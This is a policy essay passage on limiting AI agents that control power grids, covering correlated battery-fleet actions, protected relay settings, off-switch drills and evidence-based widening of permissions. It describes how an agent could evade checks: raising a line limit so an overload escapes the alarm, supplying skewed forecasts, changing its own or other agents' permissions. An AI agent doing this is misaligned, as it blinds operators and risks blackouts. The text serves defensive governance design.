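A cap on each agent does not limit their combined effect. Suppose 15 companies use the same model to manage their battery fleets, and each fleet is supplying 200 megawatts. If the model misreads a price signal and every fleet stops supplying power at once, the grid loses 3,000 megawatts.

15 × 200 MW = 3,000 MW

Every company has stayed within its cap, and no single company's logs would show anything wrong. But continental Europe's system operators size their fastest reserve around a loss of exactly this size, 3,000 megawatts. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, calls this the reference incident, meaning the worst combination of outages that the operators expect. It also covers a sudden surplus of the same size.

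The operators start with a reserve equal to the reference incident and simulate at least 200 years of operation. They then add 100 megawatts at a time until the simulations show a shortfall no more than once in 20 years. The reserve they hold may therefore exceed 3,000 megawatts. Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* adopted this method in December 2025.

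According to ENTSO-E, this reserve typically acts within 30 seconds, so the grid should survive the loss of the 15 fleets if nothing else goes wrong. But there might be little or no reserve left if a power station then failed. A sixteenth fleet would bring the loss to 3,200 megawatts. If the cap limited a fleet's output instead of the change in its output, a fleet could go from supplying 200 megawatts to drawing 200, and 15 fleets doing that together would shift the balance by 6,000 megawatts.

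No AI fleet is known to have done this, but other equipment with separate owners does change its power demand at the same time. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) found a ripple in grid frequency that repeats every minute in nine grids around the world. They traced it to batteries in uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running during a power cut. The controllers of these batteries run regular self-tests, and many set their clocks by the same internet time service, so the extra demand tends to come early in each minute. On Mallorca, the ripple appeared only after companies installed batteries there in 2024.

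The ripple is small but large enough to activate reserves repeatedly. In the Nordic grid it regularly exceeds 0.01 hertz, while normal operation allows 0.1 hertz either way. Hartmann and colleagues do not rule out other contributors, but a shared clock seems to have been enough to make the batteries act together, even though nobody designed them to and the units they measured came from more than one manufacturer.

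Data centres have produced a much larger example. *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (2026) cites a review by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Data centres there dropped 2,970 megawatts of demand without warning, and the resulting voltage disturbance made others drop a further 1,099. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) concludes from such events that planners have to study both the initial fault and how connected sites respond to it collectively. But *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) finds that planning and monitoring treat demand at different places as independent.

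Control of solar inverters is already concentrated in this way. pv Europe reports that each of seven brands could remotely control more than 10,000 megawatts of installed capacity. Bayern Innovativ's *Lack of safety standards jeopardizes grid stability* cites simulations by the consultancy DNV in which a coordinated shutdown of 3,000 megawatts of solar power had a significant effect on the European grid. DNV's report for SolarPower Europe, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, recommends that companies control such fleets only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. That would help against attackers, but not against a mistake in a model that everyone has installed legitimately.

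The system operator could address the problem more directly by capping how much power any one model may move across the whole grid within 30 seconds. With a cap of 1,000 megawatts, each of the 15 fleets could move about 67 megawatts, or five could keep their 200 megawatts each. The system operator would need a register of which model and version each fleet runs. It would also have to count fleets that use different models but follow the same price signal or forecast, which is much harder.

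Staggering the fleets' actions may be cheaper. If the fleets spread a 3,000-megawatt change over ten minutes, the grid has to absorb 300 megawatts a minute, which gives slower reserves and operators time to respond. *Functional role of synchronization* (2025) describes a related aim of using water heaters' flexibility while minimising the chance that they synchronise. But when frequency falls, every battery should supply more power at once, so a shared cap needs an exception for this response, with fixed settings that the system operator has approved.

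### Protected settings

This line allows relays however AI is defined, because they act on their settings but do not choose them. It also prevents some of the worst cases. If a power line with a limit of 500 megawatts carries 540, it is overloaded by 8%. An agent that could raise the limit to 600 would make the same flow appear to be a comfortable 90% of the limit, and neither the alarm nor the gate would detect the overload.

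Compliance is easier to check under this line than under any of the other five. An inspector can look up which accounts may write to relays, limit tables, load-shedding lists and access controls, confirm that the agent has none of them, and check the logs for changes. The inspector does not need to understand the model. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would require developers to prove that a system will not cross a line, but concedes that developers of systems based on large language models probably cannot. A company that withholds those credentials from the agent only has to show that its access controls work.

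The best argument against this line is that it would forbid an agent from correcting fixed settings, even when finding and correcting them quickly could prevent a blackout. Such settings contributed to the blackouts in Spain and South Australia.

The line still allows an agent to look for bad settings and propose better ones. In both countries, the wrong settings had been in place long before the event, so people would have had time to review a proposal. Nobody knew the settings were wrong, and an agent with read-only access to them could help find such errors. If settings have to change with the weather or the layout of the grid, engineers can approve several sets in advance and use fixed logic to switch between them.

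A harder case is a setting that turns out to be wrong during an emergency. In 2011 an automatic scheme separated San Diego from the north because the current had passed 8,000 amps. An agent with authority over the scheme could have raised the threshold and kept the connection a little longer. That might have given operators time to disconnect customers, or it might have spread the collapse northwards. Nobody could have worked out which in the 26 seconds available. Under this line the agent may only raise the alarm, so sometimes there will be an outage that the agent could have prevented.

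The line also has loopholes. An agent without access to a limit may still control the data that the limit depends on. If software calculates a power line's rating from a temperature forecast and the agent supplies the forecast, a forecast ten degrees too low raises the rating. An agent could also give a second agent wider access, unless the ban on changing its own permissions also covers other agents' permissions. A generator's voltage target is hard to classify because it is a setting, but one that operators adjust all the time. A list of named settings would deal with most of this, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

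The line does not prevent bad actions within the limits. For example, it would not stop the order with the two stations swapped or the actions of the 15 fleets, because neither changes a setting.

### Switching the agent off

Removability concerns what a company can still do without its agent. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want companies to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

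Human control also depends on trained staff. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume permanent automation is close. A utility that stopped recruiting control-room operators would not notice the effect at first, because its experienced operators would still be there. Ten years later it might no longer have the staff to switch the agent off, even though no single purchase or retirement had crossed a line.

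One objection is that grids already depend on machines. People could not do the work of relays, and a modern control room would struggle without state estimation. A line that covered all automation would prohibit the grid as it now runs, so supporters of a line that covers only AI have to explain why depending on AI is worse. One reason is that a company may suddenly have to stop using a model, for example because someone finds a flaw in it or the vendor withdraws it, and every other company using that model would have to stop at the same time. Relays keep working even if their maker goes out of business. This reason is convincing for agents that run on a vendor's computers, but weaker for a small trained model inside a device that the utility owns.

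Configuration files can show that an off switch exists, but not that the grid would run well after someone used it. Testing that requires crews to practice running the grid without the agent. A company with five crews could switch the agent off for one shift a month, so that each crew worked without it two or three times a year. These drills would also show how many extra people the shift needed. If the agent failed within seconds of an emergency, conventional equipment would have to take over before any crew could, so the drills should include that handover.

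Removability would let people stop an agent after its first bad action, but it would not prevent that action. People might hesitate to stop an agent if they needed it to keep the power on.

### Red lines, permissions and evidence

None of the six lines passes all four tests alone, so a company or regulator would need a combination. Suppose it adopts protected settings, removability, the action cap and a shared cap for fleets. The agent then cannot raise a power line's limit, the company can switch the agent off, and the 15 fleets cannot move 3,000 megawatts together. But the order with the two stations swapped moves only 170 megawatts and changes no setting, so a gate or a careful operator would still have to catch it.

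Not every part of this combination should be called a "red line". Global Partners Digital (2026) reserves the term for harms inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard can prevent, and separates them from harms that better design or oversight can reduce. Most mistakes in grid control are of the second kind. If an agent has moved 20 megawatts at a time without trouble for a year, its owner may reasonably let it move 50. The action cap and the rule that a person must approve switching orders are therefore ordinary permissions.

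A record of good behaviour, however long, does not show that an agent can safely control its own permissions, because the agent built that record without that control. Evidence that an agent is safe comes from watching it under particular limits. If the agent can change those limits, the old evidence no longer applies, and nobody has decided to take the new risk. The same argument applies to control over the operating limits that a gate uses to check the agent.

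Letting an agent set load-shedding priorities should be a red line for another reason. These priorities determine whether a hospital, a factory or a suburb loses power first, and the people who lose it are entitled to an explanation from someone accountable. An agent may still calculate the effects of each possible order of disconnection.

The argument is weaker for protection settings in general. A trained model might eventually be allowed to adjust one relay within a narrow range, as long as engineers chose the range and the agent that the model checked had no access to the model. A permanent ban on all such changes would be easier to enforce but would probably forbid some useful equipment. Regulators could begin with the broad ban and make exceptions for particular devices.

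For the permissions that can widen, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose bounded autonomy, with four modes of human oversight matched to task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences. They also warn that AI trained on ordinary uncertainty handles cascading failures poorly, so good performance on normal days is weak evidence for emergencies. Al-Refai and colleagues want a framework for agents similar to the graded certification used in aviation and car safety. They also stress that a system has to detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for and fall back to something safer.

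The formula for failure-free trials shows how slowly an agent's permissions should widen. Suppose an agent proposes 20 redispatch orders a day and people review every one. After 300 orders without a serious error, which takes 15 days, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free orders, or 150 days. If the vendor replaces the model every 90 days, the count reaches only 1,800 before restarting, so the limit never falls below about 0.17%. A company that wants to widen its agent's permissions may therefore have to accept fewer updates.

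A serious error should narrow the permission again, and the company should decide in advance by how much. Even a perfect record at one company is almost no evidence of how 15 fleets would behave together, so the system operator would have to set the shared cap and decide when to raise it.
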